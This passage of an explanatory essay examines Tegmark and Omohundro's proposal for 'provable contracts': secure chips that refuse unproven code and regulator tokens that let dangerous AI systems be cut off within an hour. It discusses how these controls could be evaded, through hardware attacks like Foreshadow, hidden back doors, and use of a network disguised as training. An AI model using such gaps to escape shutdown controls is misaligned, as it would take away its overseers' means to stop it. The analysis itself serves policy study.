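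They also want powerful chips to enforce the rule by blocking unproven code. They call secure hardware that checks actions in this way a provable contract. It is meant to make breaking the rule impossible, whereas a court can only punish a company after it breaks the rule.

Under one possible contract, a regulator would send every approved data centre a digital token once an hour, and the chips would stop working when their token expired. If an AI system turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would stop sending tokens, and the system would have no working chips within an hour. Other contracts could limit a chip to one location or give a program an expiry date. Further contracts would control who may change the rules, so that an attacker couldn't get around them by rewriting them.

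Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

Some of the hardware already existed when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. Apple's devices have a protected area for secret keys, and Intel sells processors with a similar feature. But this hardware is far from provably secure. In 2018, researchers extracted secrets from Intel's version with an attack called Foreshadow. A dishonest factory could also add a tiny hidden component that opens a back door after a rare sequence of instructions. They therefore list tamper detection and a mathematical framework for such hardware as research problems, and in 2026 Ammann still counted tamper-revealing hardware among her programme's unsolved problems.

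Even if the hardware worked perfectly, a rule requiring it would have two gaps. Chips that people already own don't check for proofs, so a rule for new chips would take years to have much effect. And because of the conflict McCluskey noticed, the rule would have to exempt the training of neural networks, so a company could claim to be training a network while actually using it. Inspectors would have to tell the difference, which requires the kind of human judgement the hardware was supposed to replace.

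### Could one company start alone?

A company can sell verified software without waiting for anyone else. The start-ups already do, and Google and Apple have verified important code without any rival doing the same. The benefits don't depend on what other companies deploy. If a hospital's servers are provably closed to intruders, they are also closed to an AI that another company has carelessly released.

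A company acting alone would find it much harder to keep its best networks off the market. Suppose verified software can do 30% of the work customers now pay for neural networks to do. A company that sold only that software would lose the other 70% to its rivals, while a company that sold both would lose nothing. As long as Hatfield-Dodds's leftover tasks are valuable, companies will gain from adding verified software but lose business if they replace their networks with it.

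Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their approach could be very expensive. They note that the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year, and ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. This is a good argument for humanity to pay, but a weaker one for a single company. The company would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit, and its restraint wouldn't stop rivals from deploying their own networks.

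Tegmark and Omohundro propose using provable contracts to counter the competitive pressure that pushes companies toward selfish choices. For example, two rivals could agree that each one's chips will not run unproven networks as long as the other's chips won't either. Each would know at once if the other broke the agreement, so neither would have to rely on a promise. But both would need the hardware before they could sign, and a third company without it could ignore the agreement. Governments could require all three to install the hardware, though Tegmark and Omohundro warn that corporations have become increasingly good at influencing their regulators.
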